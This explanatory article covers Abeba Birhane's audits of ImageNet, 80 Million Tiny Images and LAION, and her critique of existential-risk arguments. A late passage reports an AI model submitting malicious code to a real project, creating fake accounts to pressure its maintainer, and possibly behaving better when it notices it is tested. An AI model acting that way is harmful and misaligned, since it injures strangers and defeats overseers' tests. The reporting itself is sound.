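# Abeba Birhane: dataset audits, criticism of existential-risk arguments, and the UN advisory body on AI

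## The 2020 audit of ImageNet and 80 Million Tiny Images

Abeba Birhane is an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist who examines the data that universities and companies use to train AI systems. She studied psychology, philosophy and cognitive science, then did her doctorate in the Complex Software Lab at University College Dublin. In her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), she wrote that people who build image datasets rarely ask where the pictures come from or whether the people in them agreed. She later audited the LAION datasets behind image generators, and she now heads a research group at Trinity College Dublin. She first became widely known in the summer of 2020 through *Large Datasets*, a paper she wrote with Vinay Prabhu, chief scientist at the Californian privacy start-up UnifyID. Within days after it appeared, the makers of 80 Million Tiny Images, a much-cited image collection,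 withdrew the dataset.

The paper is a dataset audit, a systematic outside check of what a training dataset contains, how its makers gathered it and what harm it may do. The contents matter because an image classifier learns from many thousands of labelled pictures rather than from written rules about what, say, a cat looks like. For each picture, the program computes a score for every label on its list, and a training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the given label would score a little higher next time. After enough rounds, the program can score pictures that were not in the training set. But it learns what each label means only from the pictures under that label, and it can only classify an object or a person with a label that someone chose to put on the list.

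### How slurs became class names

Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman built 80 Million Tiny Images to find out how much a very large number of pictures could by itself improve object recognition. Their paper, *80 million tiny images*, describes how they extracted every non-abstract noun from WordNet, a database of English nouns arranged by meaning, and searched for all 75,846 of them on seven image search engines, including Google and Flickr. Over eight months, they automatically downloaded about 97 million pictures. Removing blanks and duplicates left 79,302,017 pictures under 75,062 nouns, and the team shrank each picture to 32 by 32 pixels so that the whole collection would fit on a single hard disk.

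The label on each picture was the noun used to search for it. The builders knew that these labels were imprecise (they measured how often the search engines returned the wrong animal) and expected the number of images to make up for the errors. But WordNet, like any large dictionary, contains slurs. The builders searched for these along with the other nouns and added the resulting images to the collection with the slurs as labels.

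ImageNet, the dataset of 14 million larger pictures that helped set off the deep-learning boom in computer vision, also took its categories from WordNet. Its builders were more careful. In 2009 they dropped nouns whose WordNet entry carried a mark such as "offensive" or "slur", and they paid crowdworkers to check the pictures against the labels. Plenty got through all the same. In September 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published *Excavating AI*, a critique of ImageNet that showed derogatory labels attached to photographs of real people. ImageNet's own team then reported on its categories for people. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, had twelve graduate students go through all 2,832 of them, and the students marked 1,593 as potentially offensive. Of the 1,239 that remained, the team judged only 158 to be visual at all. (One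 cannot tell from a photograph whether somebody is a philanthropist.)

Others had found slurs in a dataset built on WordNet before Prabhu and Birhane, who credit both earlier efforts. Prabhu and Birhane audited Tiny Images, which nobody had done before, and the subset of 1,000 ImageNet categories that most researchers use. The earlier ImageNet review had dealt with the categories for people in the full dataset and left that subset unchanged. Only three of the subset's categories (scuba diver, bridegroom, baseball player) are kinds of people, but people appear throughout it in pictures filed under objects.

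### What the auditors counted

For Tiny Images the method was plain counting. Prabhu and Birhane went through the class names, picked out offensive ones and recorded how many images stood under each. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* gives nearly 2,000 for the N-word alone, and mentions "child molester" and "rape suspect" among the other labels. This is the firmest part of the audit. The evidence is a list of names with a number beside each, and anyone with a copy of the dataset could repeat the count. The auditors also looked at Tencent ML-Images, a Chinese dataset of 18 million pictures, and found at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that ImageNet's team had rejected still in use there. (They describe those categories as "non-imageable", which is a slip. Yang and colleagues had rejected them as unsafe.)

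The problem with ImageNet was in the pictures themselves, and 1.3 million were too many to check by hand, so Prabhu and Birhane ran pre-trained models over the 1,000-category subset to estimate how many people appeared in it, their age and gender, and how much nudity each category contained. InsightFace, a face-analysis toolkit, found 101,070 people in 83,436 images. DEX, a model that produces more false positives, found 132,201 in the training images alone. Prabhu and Birhane report a prevalence of 7.6 to 10.3 percent, but they divide the number of people by the number of pictures, so a group photograph counts several times. InsightFace detected faces in a little over 6 percent of the pictures.

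The search for voyeuristic and pornographic pictures went in stages:

1. A nudity classifier gave each image a probability for each of five types: drawings, hentai, neutral, porn and "sexy". The auditors added up the probabilities for hentai, porn and "sexy" to get one score per image, and averaged the scores over each category.
2. They plotted those averages against the estimated gender of the people shown and let a clustering algorithm group the categories. One group stood out, consisting of bikini, brassiere, miniskirt and two kinds of swimsuit. The models put the average age of the people in these categories between 25 and 30, and took most of them for women.
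3. Five volunteers looked through the roughly 7,000 images that this left. The auditors kept only those on which all five agreed.

The result was 61 or 62 images (the paper gives both figures) showing beach voyeurism, exposed genitals, pornography or views up women's skirts. The bikini category alone contained 24 pictures of women photographed on beaches without their knowledge.

That is under one percent of the 7,000 images, and it is a poor guide to ImageNet as a whole. The figure is best read as a minimum, because the screen used category averages, so one voyeuristic picture in a category of park benches would never have reached a volunteer, and the unanimity rule excluded every doubtful case. Context also complicates the count. An explicit image from the kimono category was a work by the Japanese photographer Nobuyoshi Araki, which would be treated as art in some countries and be illegal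 to possess in others. Separately, the auditors found infants and children in 30 categories, with a very high density of infants in some, such as "crib" and "bib".

The auditors used software that guesses gender from a face, a practice they themselves call "scientifically flawed" and open to systematic abuse. Their own data support this criticism. Across the 1,000 categories, the two models agreed closely on how many people there were (a correlation of 0.973), but much less on the gender balance (0.723) and less still on age (0.567). The close agreement supports the headcount, but the finding that men outnumber women by almost three to one, and are on average nearly eight years older, deserves much less trust. So does a side result that flutes and violins tend to appear with women, and drums and trumpets with men. The five dozen images hardly depend on the gender models, which only helped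 to choose where the volunteers should look.

### Consent

Most of the paper is argument, mainly about consent. Prabhu and Birhane list six large image collections that include pictures of people, among them ImageNet, Tiny Images and Google's unpublished JFT-300M, and give the number of consensual images in each as zero. They base this figure on how the makers collected the pictures, not on a survey of the people shown. The builders of Tiny Images had themselves reported that 23 percent of its images contained people, or about 18 million pictures.

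Medicine and psychology have required informed consent since the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and Prabhu and Birhane ask why computer vision should be exempt. They reject the usual defence, that the data are anonymous because no names are attached, on the grounds that a face cannot be averaged into a statistic. They also tested how well the missing names protect people, using a reverse image search engine that, for a small fee, finds other web pages showing the same face. They easily traced people in the dataset, most of them women, to their real identities, and found teachers, medical professionals and academics. They alerted the curators but published no details, for fear of drawing attention to the victims. Such a match could seriously harm a sex worker in a country that punishes sex work, or anyone open to blackmail.

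Another common defence is that many of the pictures carry a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a photographer's work. Google's Open Images dataset relies on such licences. Prabhu and Birhane call the inference from licence to consent a fallacy, because the licence covers only the copyright, which usually belongs to the photographer, and the person photographed has not signed it. They cite Chang v. Virgin Mobile, a case in which a phone company's advertising used a photograph of a schoolgirl that had been shared online under such a licence. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the licences, has likewise stated that copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy". In Open Images, the auditors found pictures of children and confirmed with the person who had uploaded them that nobody had agreed to this use.

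Prabhu and Birhane seem plainly right on this narrow point, but the law is less clear-cut. In her thesis, Birhane reads the EU's data protection regulation as calling for explicit consent from everyone pictured. However, consent is only one of the regulation's six lawful grounds for processing personal data, and the regulation makes allowances for research. Blurring faces goes a long way towards preventing strangers from identifying and harming the people in the pictures, but it does little to address the concern that researchers treat other people's images as raw material. Prabhu and Birhane have both concerns, and their proposed remedies sometimes address one and sometimes the other.

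They wanted the curators to delete the offensive categories and the voyeuristic images, or to replace the images with new ones of people who had consented and been paid. They acknowledged that only rich institutions could afford this and that the people who posed might mostly be poor. They also proposed blurring faces, training on synthetic images, telling crowdworkers to reject objectionable images at the start, and asking search engines to remove those images from their indexes. Each dataset should come with an "audit card", a one-page statement of its purpose, how it was collected and its known faults, and they made one for ImageNet as an example. Above all, they wanted mandatory ethics boards, like those that approve research on human subjects, to review large datasets before anyone builds them. ImageNet's curators later blurred the faces, which Birhane's thesis counts among the effects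 of the audit.

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

The preprint came out in late June 2020. According to The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020), the technology site The Register then alerted MIT to what the dataset contained. On Monday, June 29, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman posted a letter on the website of their MIT laboratory. They apologised, announced that the dataset was permanently offline, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. VentureBeat reported that they named the audit as the source of their information. The Register's alert may have sped up their response.

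The curators traced the slurs to their automated data collection, which drew on WordNet. They said they withdrew the whole dataset because people would struggle to recognise the content of 80 million images of 32 by 32 pixels, and manual inspection, "even if feasible", could not guarantee the removal of every offensive picture. They added that such material alienates people whom the field is trying to include and contributes to bias in the systems trained on it.

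Prabhu and Birhane had only recommended that the curators delete the offensive categories, as ImageNet's team planned to do, and keep the rest. This was quite feasible for the labels. The list had 75,000 nouns, but twelve students had managed nearly 3,000 categories at ImageNet, and the worst entries are easy to spot. The curators' reason for going further applies to the pictures, and there it is hard to answer. A voyeuristic photograph can be filed under a harmless noun, and the images are too small for a person or a program to notice it reliably.

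The withdrawal of Tiny Images also conflicted with Prabhu and Birhane's plea for large datasets to be open so that others could audit them. They could say almost nothing about JFT-300M, a dataset of 300 million images, because it was closed to them. They could examine Tiny Images because it was open, and it was then withdrawn. Other institutions might well conclude that it is safer never to publish their datasets. Birhane herself soon expressed doubts about withdrawal, writing with Prabhu and Kahembwe in *Multimodal datasets* (2021) that closing datasets after audits like theirs "is often a step backwards", since it does little about the underlying problems.

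Withdrawing a dataset also doesn't remove the copies people already have. In *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (2021), Peng and colleagues followed two datasets that their makers had retracted: MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of faces, and DukeMTMC, which came from surveillance cameras on the Duke University campus. More than 120 papers used them in the 18 months after the retractions, according to VentureBeat's *AI datasets are prone to mismanagement, study finds*. (Birhane has twice listed Tiny Images among the datasets in that study, but the third was Labeled Faces in the Wild.) There is less evidence about Tiny Images, but *The Problem of Zombie Datasets* (2021), by Frances Corry and colleagues, includes it among withdrawn datasets that still circulate and that researchers still cite.

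CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the best-known descendants of 80 Million Tiny Images, stayed online after it was withdrawn. Each has 60,000 images, few enough for quick experiments, and *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) confirms that both are samples of Tiny Images. Neither contains the slurs found in Tiny Images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, all animals or vehicles, and its makers paid students to check the labels, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues recount in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). The consent problem remains, at least in CIFAR-100, which has classes for babies, boys, girls, men and women, with pictures from the same search engines as Tiny Images. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses both sets and describes CIFAR-10 as a commonly used benchmark.

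In Science Foundation Ireland's press release *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020), Birhane said that systems built on such data would have "dire" consequences in hiring, security and policing. The audit measured what was in the dataset, not what classifiers trained on it did. A model trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 cannot produce a slur because none of those classes is a slur, but a model trained on the full set of nouns could. Nobody has established how many of the about 1,700 papers that cite Tiny Images trained a model on the full set, or whether any such model reached an employer or a police force.

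## The LAION audits and the Mozilla fellowship, 2021 to 2024

After the makers of Tiny Images withdrew it, Birhane and Prabhu turned to newer datasets that pair each picture with a caption instead of a one-word label. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from these pairs. LAION, a German non-profit, publishes some of the largest open collections of them. Birhane audited its LAION-400M dataset in 2021 and compared it with the much larger LAION-2B-en in 2023. In 2023 and 2024 she also tested models that others had trained on the two datasets, a step the 2020 audit did not include.

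### How LAION chose its pictures

The captions are alt text, which web pages attach to images so that screen readers can describe them to blind visitors. Many websites omit it, and others fill it with file names or keywords for search engines. LAION took its images and alt text from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of billions of web pages, and needed an efficient way to discard pairs whose text was unrelated to the image.

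LAION filtered its pairs of pictures and captions with CLIP, a model from OpenAI. One part of CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another turns a text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained the two parts together on 400 million captioned pictures, so that a picture and its own caption would get lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between the lists measures the match, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for no relation. Even accurate captions often score only about 0.3. LAION dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, which left 413,871,335 pairs in LAION-400M.

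This filter checks whether a text fits a picture, so it can let through a pornographic image with an obscene but accurate caption. LAION also used CLIP to tag each pair as "unlikely", "unsure" or "NSFW" (not safe for work), but left the tagged pairs in the dataset for users to remove.

### The 2021 audit

LAION put a search page online along with the dataset. In September 2021 Birhane, Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe, of the University of Edinburgh, used it to search for ordinary words. *Multimodal datasets* reports that "Asian", "Nigerian", "Latina", "aunty", "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother), "big" and "small" all brought up images from pornographic sites. Some of the images showed rape, and others were doctored pictures of female celebrities.

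The search page ran on CLIP, so the results might have reflected CLIP's associations more than the contents of the dataset. The auditors therefore downloaded the complete list of captions and web addresses and searched it for three words. "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, appeared in 34,516 captions. In 34 percent of these, the caption or the address also contained one of seven terms, including "porn", "sex", "hot" and "adult". The share was 28 percent for "Latina" and 16 percent for "nun", whereas LAION had put the NSFW share of the whole dataset at under one percent.

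These percentages are rough, and the images the auditors found are stronger evidence. If the check matched parts of words, as a plain text search does, it counted every "photo" in a web address as a match for "hot". The auditors also gave no figures for comparison words such as "man". LAION's own tags gave a much lower count, marking only 164 of the 11,782 suspect "Desi" pairs as NSFW and 9,327 as "unlikely". The auditors concluded that the tags were unreliable, but their word list may account for part of the gap. They themselves wrote that proper filtering needs better tools than word matching.

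They also tested the CLIP filter on their own captions. For a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins, a caption that described her as an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, below the 0.3 cutoff, so LAION would have discarded the pair. A caption that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31 and would have passed. For Barack Obama's official portrait, an accurate caption scored below the cutoff, while one calling him an illegal president born in Kenya scored above it.

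Birhane and her co-authors wrote these captions themselves rather than finding them in LAION-400M. The housewife caption also mentions the smile and the jumpsuit, which are visible in the picture, so those details rather than sexism may have raised its score. The examples show that the filter can reject a true caption and accept a false one for the same picture, but they don't measure how often it favours demeaning captions. The auditors stressed how easily they had produced the examples.

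They commended LAION for opening up a kind of dataset that large companies had until then kept to themselves. But they thought the licence, which allowed almost any use, was reckless, and suggested that a release restricted to non-commercial research might be defensible.

### The Mozilla fellowship and the Hate Content Rate

In 2022 Birhane became a Senior Fellow in Trustworthy AI at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. According to a profile by Shandukani Mulaudzi, the fellowship lasted 15 months and ended in May 2023, and she stayed on as a consultant and later as a senior adviser. During the fellowship she studied the tools that crop photographs for social media feeds, and found that Twitter's, Apple's and Google's tools favoured white people over Black people. Her main project was a second LAION audit.

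In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) asked whether the proportion of hateful captions stays the same as a dataset grows. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the 2.32 billion English image-caption pairs in LAION-5B. Their question addressed a common argument for collecting data without much checking. The Google team behind ALIGN, a private dataset of more than a billion captioned images, had argued that size makes up for bad captions because the good ones will outweigh them.

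They drew 100,000 captions at random from each of the files that make up the two datasets, 32 files for the smaller and 128 for the larger. That gave them 3.2 million and 12.8 million captions. An open-source program called pysentimiento then gave every caption three scores between 0 and 1, for how likely it was to be hateful, targeted (aimed at a particular person or group) and aggressive. From these they calculated a Hate Content Rate:

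Hate Content Rate = 100 × (number of captions scoring above the threshold) ÷ (number of captions sampled)

With the threshold at 0.5, the rate of flagged captions was 0.298 percent in LAION-400M and 0.344 percent in LAION-2B-en, a relative rise of about 15 percent, or about one extra flagged caption in 2,200. The paper's abstract gives a deliberately cautious figure of "nearly 12%", which compares the top of the smaller dataset's confidence interval (0.304) with the bottom of the larger one's (0.341). At these rates, the full LAION-400M dataset would contain about 1.2 million flagged captions and the full LAION-2B-en about 8 million.

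The rate of hateful content was 12 percent higher in the larger dataset. When the Mozilla Foundation (2023) announced the results, it misreported this as "12% more instances". The larger dataset has more than six times as many instances, mostly because it is more than five times as big.

Birhane and her colleagues give 0.298 and 0.344 percent both as the rates for captions that exceed the threshold on any of the three scores and as the rates for "hateful" alone. Both can be right only if almost no caption was targeted or aggressive without also being hateful, yet two of the five sample captions printed in the preprint are. One set of figures is therefore probably mislabelled, and *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), the version for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, repeats both. A labelling mistake would hardly affect the comparison, because the larger dataset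 had the higher rate on each of the three scores and at every threshold, and the rates varied too little between individual files for the difference to be a sampling accident.

The absolute numbers are less reliable because the program makes mistakes. It gave high "hateful" scores to pornographic titles and to a political headline about immigrants and taxes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless caption in 500, those errors would amount to 0.2 percent of all captions, more than half of the total flagged in either dataset. The comparison between the datasets is more reliable because the same program scored both. Birhane and her colleagues asked others to repeat the count with different classifiers, and released their scores for all 16 million captions.

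The conference version added a test of LAION's safety filter for images. By then LAION was giving each picture in the larger dataset a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), and it recommended removing everything from 0.5 upwards. Pysentimiento rated the captions of about 6 percent of the pictures this would remove as hateful, compared with 0.24 percent for the "safe" pictures. But there were so many more "safe" pictures that about two-thirds of the hateful captions would stay in the dataset. Some of them described sexual violence against women beside an inoffensive picture. A filter that checks only the images can't catch these, so the auditors recommended checking text and image together.

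### Testing the models

The preprint's most widely repeated result came from a second experiment, on existing models trained with the two datasets. Birhane and her colleagues took the models from OpenCLIP, a public collection of CLIP-type models that included versions of the same design trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B-en.

For pictures they used the Chicago Face Dataset, which has 597 people who had consented, been paid and stated their own race and gender. All wear the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. The models had to match each face to one of eight labels: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal or suspicious person. OpenAI had used the last seven in its own bias test of CLIP, and the auditors added "human being". They put each label into the sentence "A photo of a ..." and computed the match *c* between sentence and face. A standard formula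 then converts the eight matches into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of label *j* = exp(100 × *c*ⱼ) ÷ (sum of exp(100 × *c*) over all eight labels)

The factor of 100 magnifies small differences. A label that leads another by 0.01 is 2.7 times as probable, and one that leads by 0.03 is 20 times as probable.

In ViT-L/14, the largest model design available for both datasets, the share of faces whose top label was "human being" fell from 18.6 percent with the smaller dataset to 9.4 percent with the larger. The share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 14 to 77.4 percent (from 13 to 72 of 93 faces), and the share of Black women rose from 21.2 to 41.3 percent. The average probability of "criminal" for Black men also rose, from 0.22 to 0.65, so the increase did not come only from faces that had already been close to receiving that label.

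The follow-up complicates this picture. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, ran the same test on 14 OpenCLIP models, though only three designs existed in versions for both datasets. The two smaller designs, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, moved in the opposite direction from the large one:

| Design | Black men labelled "criminal", trained on LAION-400M | Trained on LAION-2B-en |
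|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 99.5% | 79.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.0% | 49.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | 12.4% | 77.4% |

(The 12.4 percent differs from the earlier 14 percent apparently because the follow-up averaged two saved versions of the model.) So in two of the three designs, models trained on more data assigned fewer "criminal" labels. The paper reports this in its abstract and in its discussion of the history of racism, yet that discussion concludes that larger training datasets worsen racial stereotypes, particularly against Black people. When the Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced the study, it mentioned the rises in the large model but not the falls in the small ones. The 2023 preprint had warned that switching to the smaller designs could reverse the result, though its main text reported figures only for the large one.

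Birhane and colleagues report that every model, regardless of its training dataset, labeled Black and Latino faces "criminal" more often than white and Asian faces. This supports the claim that these models are racially biased, but not the claim that larger datasets make the bias worse.

The paper contradicts itself on the animal labels. It reports scores close to zero for "gorilla" and the other animals in every model, but in the next sentences it describes the models as choosing those labels for people. The first statement fits better with the results of *DataComp* (2023), a study of how to select image-text data. Its models, trained on a different web collection, put human faces in non-human categories at most 0.1 percent of the time in a similar test.

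The set-up also pushes up the "criminal" numbers for everyone. The models had to pick one of eight labels, and the only harmless one was "human being", which people rarely write under a photograph. A neutral face in a plain T-shirt on a white background also looks rather like a police photograph. The large model trained on the larger dataset labelled even 61 percent of white men "criminal". The 77 percent figure for Black men is therefore not a good guide to how often such a model would call them criminals in ordinary use, though the set-up doesn't explain why they fared worse than white men in the same T-shirts. The auditors acknowledged that using a synonym for "human being" might change the outcome.

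### Does size do the damage?

Birhane said in Mozilla's 2023 announcement that "scale only degrades the datasets further". But size alone cannot raise the proportion of hateful captions, since a random tenth of LAION-2B-en would have about the same proportion as the whole. If the larger dataset is worse, LAION must have gathered or filtered the additional pairs differently.

LAION lowered the CLIP threshold from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger dataset, and Birhane and colleagues name this as a possible cause of the higher hate rate. They also suggest that the larger dataset may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl. The first explanation would be fairly easy to test, because LAION's files list the CLIP score of every pair. Someone could remove the pairs below 0.30 from the LAION-2B-en sample and measure the hate rate again.

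One could defend Birhane's wording by arguing that the pursuit of size led to the looser threshold. *More Scraped Data, Greater Bias*, a newsletter article on the 2023 study, makes roughly this point, saying that people who want larger datasets often relax their filters to get them. That is plausible, and Birhane and her colleagues suspected that LAION had lowered the threshold to get past five billion pairs. But a developer could collect more data and keep the stricter filter, so the harm is avoidable, which "scale only degrades" does not suggest.

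The two ViT-L/14 models that the auditors compared differed in training time as well as training data. Beaumont (2022), writing on LAION's behalf in *Large Scale OpenCLIP*, reports that the model trained on LAION-400M processed 12 billion image-text pairs, counting repeats, while the one trained on LAION-2B-en processed 32 billion, in batches more than twice as large. The auditors conceded that batch size and training time probably influenced the results, but still wrote that the harm "could be directly attributed to dataset scaling", a claim their experiment cannot support because it did not separate the effect of the dataset from these other differences.

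A fairer comparison was possible. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, had also trained ViT-L/14 on LAION-400M for 34 billion pairs, nearly as long as the model trained on the larger dataset, LAION-2B-en. They had trained a small model on a random 400 million pairs from LAION-2B-en too, and found that it performed about as well as one trained on LAION-400M. They measured accuracy rather than bias, but the face test could be given to models trained for equally long on LAION-400M, LAION-2B-en and the random sample. Because the sample matches LAION-400M in size and LAION-2B-en in content, this would show whether size or content makes the difference.

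Independent work gives the broader worry some support. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied bias in how CLIP models judge people from their faces. The larger a model's training dataset, the more closely the structure of its biases resembled that of human biases. They also found such biases in Stable Diffusion models that use CLIP to interpret text. This fits with the idea that models learn more of the prejudices in their sources when trained on more data, which can happen even if the proportion of hateful captions stays the same.

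LAION had never presented the data as ready for commercial products. In its Hugging Face documentation for the larger-data ViT-L/14 model, it advised against that use and argued that an open dataset lets people find dangers that would go unnoticed in a closed one. Birhane and her colleagues agreed about openness but complained that big technology companies and large institutions, which have plenty of computing power, assemble huge datasets and leave most of the checking to critical scholars with few resources. Downloading LAION-2B-en alone took 6.2 terabytes of storage.

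### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. He compared the dataset's images with databases of known abuse material, and outside child-protection specialists confirmed about 1,000 matches. LAION took both LAION-5B and LAION-400M offline. Two years earlier, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had warned that web-scale datasets take in illegal images, including those of sexual abuse, and had asked whether anyone could filter so much material reliably.

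LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It worked with child-protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, and removed 2,236 links that matched their lists of known images. This method could not identify new images, and it did not address the hateful captions that Birhane and her colleagues had counted. As with Tiny Images, the clean-up did not affect copies that people already had.

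## Her case against existential-risk and longtermist framings

Birhane's audits examined datasets already in use. In the spring of 2023, while she was finishing the second LAION audit, public debate turned to harm that AI might cause in the future. In March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. On May 30, more than 350 people signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

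An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose its future prospects, for instance under a world dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. People who argue that AI poses such a risk think developers may, within years or decades, build systems that outdo people at most kinds of thinking. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such systems pursue what people want. A system with other aims might overpower its makers, or somebody might use an obedient one to cause a catastrophe.

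Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, or on the strong version the main one. Much of its force comes from the number of people who might one day live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a deliberately low estimate by supposing that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. With lives of 100 years, that gives:

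10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth:

10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives in expectation

That is ten billion, more than everyone now alive, so almost any project that helps people today looks small beside it. A critical essay from the research centre global dis:connect quotes Bostrom on a reduction of "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point", which he valued far above a billion lives. (He got there from a much larger estimate, which includes minds run on computers and to which he gave a one percent chance of being right.)

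Refuting longtermism would not by itself show that extinction from AI is a minor concern. Even if only the 8 billion people now alive count, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million is worth 8,000 lives, and lowering it by one percentage point is worth 80 million.

Birhane's own objections are scattered across talks, interviews and short posts, including posts from June and July 2023 about OpenAI's lobbying and its Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. She argued at greater length about related questions, such as whether robots could have rights. Two of her best-known interviews, WIRED UK's *AI Is Steeped in Big Tech’s ‘Digital Colonialism’* (2023) and the Associated Press's *AI industry is influencing the world*, do not touch on existential risk.

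Birhane's case grew out of cognitive science and the history of colonialism, but it is easily confused with other people's arguments. In September 2023, TIME included both her and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru on its list of influential people in AI. In the text republished in Fana's *Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane among the TIME100 Most Influential People* (2023), Birhane talks about auditing datasets. The same text includes an attack on the ideologies of people trying to build human-level AI, which links those ideologies to eugenics, but that argument comes from Gebru and Émile Torres.

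### Understanding and agency

Birhane trained in embodied and enactive cognitive science, whose adherents hold that thinking is something a living body does in its surroundings and with other people. In C/Change's *What Machine Learning Assumes About the World*, an interview from her Mozilla fellowship, she said that a person "doesn't end at the skin". Anyone modeling a person has to decide where the person stops and the environment begins, and leave out most of the history and relationships that make the person who they are. She said the model at best captures a snapshot of a moving target.

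She and the psychologist Marek McGann applied this to language models in *Large Models of What?* (2024). They argued that claims about these models' command of language depend on two mistaken assumptions, that a language is a complete thing a program could model in full and that data can capture all of it. In their view, language is a way of acting that requires a body and other people's participation, and it is precarious, meaning that speakers have something to lose when an exchange goes wrong. Because language models have none of these features, Birhane and McGann concluded that the models are not linguistic agents "the way humans are" and cannot become so in their present form.

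One of their examples is "algospeak", the coded vocabulary people use to get past automatic moderation on social media, such as "unalive" for "kill". Users invent these words to keep platforms from removing their posts, and drop them once the filters catch up. A model can learn the words from the posts, but it doesn't risk losing an account as users do.

Her work on robot rights has the same starting point. In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), she and the design researcher Jelle van Dijk argued that robots are not the kind of thing one can grant or deny rights, because they are artefacts through which people act on one another. In 2024, with the lawyer Frank Pasquale, they added in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that the nearest legal precedent is the rights of corporations, which have mostly helped the powerful, and that a robot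 with rights could shield its manufacturer from liability.

Birhane and McGann's account of human language has serious defenders, and their warning about legal personhood is persuasive. But the case for existential risk requires only a much weaker notion of agency. People who worry about extinction generally use "agent" to mean a system that selects actions that bring about some result, as a chess program does without caring whether it wins. Such a system could do great damage even if Birhane and McGann are right on every point about language. To answer the worry, they would have to show that a system with no body and nothing at stake cannot carry out long plans in the world, which is a separate claim that experiments can test.

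### What AI systems can do

Birhane also argues that AI performs worse than advertised. She told the Irish technology site Silicon Republic that if a claim about AI sounds too good to be true, "it absolutely is too good to be true", and gave Galactica as an example. Meta presented Galactica as a model for scientific writing in November 2022 and took the public demo down within days, after users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. After joining the UN's advisory body on AI, Birhane told Silicon Republic that press coverage of generative AI was "extremely super-hyped". In *Generative AI*, a talk on November 12, 2025, she said that deployed systems "continue to fail to live up to their promises".

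For paid work, that was a fair description at the time. Mazeika and colleagues had just introduced the *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent managed 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3 percent for its Fable model. The agent still fell short on most projects, but plans based on the 2025 figure would have been badly wrong within about a year.

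A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, bears more directly on danger. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how, during the test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The institute reported that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

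Birhane could cite that last result as support, since the model produced the right sentence about harm and then acted as if it meant nothing. But this makes the model more dangerous, so its lack of understanding is not reassuring. In the test, an AI system carried out an attack in several steps, including deceiving a stranger, which is the sort of conduct that worries people like Hinton. The test doesn't show that an AI system could overpower humanity or come close to doing so. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, which may partly explain the improvement.

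Many of Birhane's other claims don't depend on AI being weak. Trinity College Dublin's *Generative AI poses major threat to democracy* reports that she told an Irish parliamentary committee about a fake video in which the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw from the election. Tens of thousands of people viewed it on Facebook before Meta removed it. The video was a threat because the technology worked well enough to fool people. Birhane also told the committee that OpenAI and other large firms now operate in Ireland on the scale of infrastructure without enough democratic oversight. That criticism becomes stronger as the firms' products improve.

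The claims that AI is overhyped and that it threatens democracy are in some tension but compatible, because a system can be unreliable about the truth and still be very good at sounding convincing. Birhane told the committee that generative AI produces its content "without any regard for truth or accuracy".

### People already harmed

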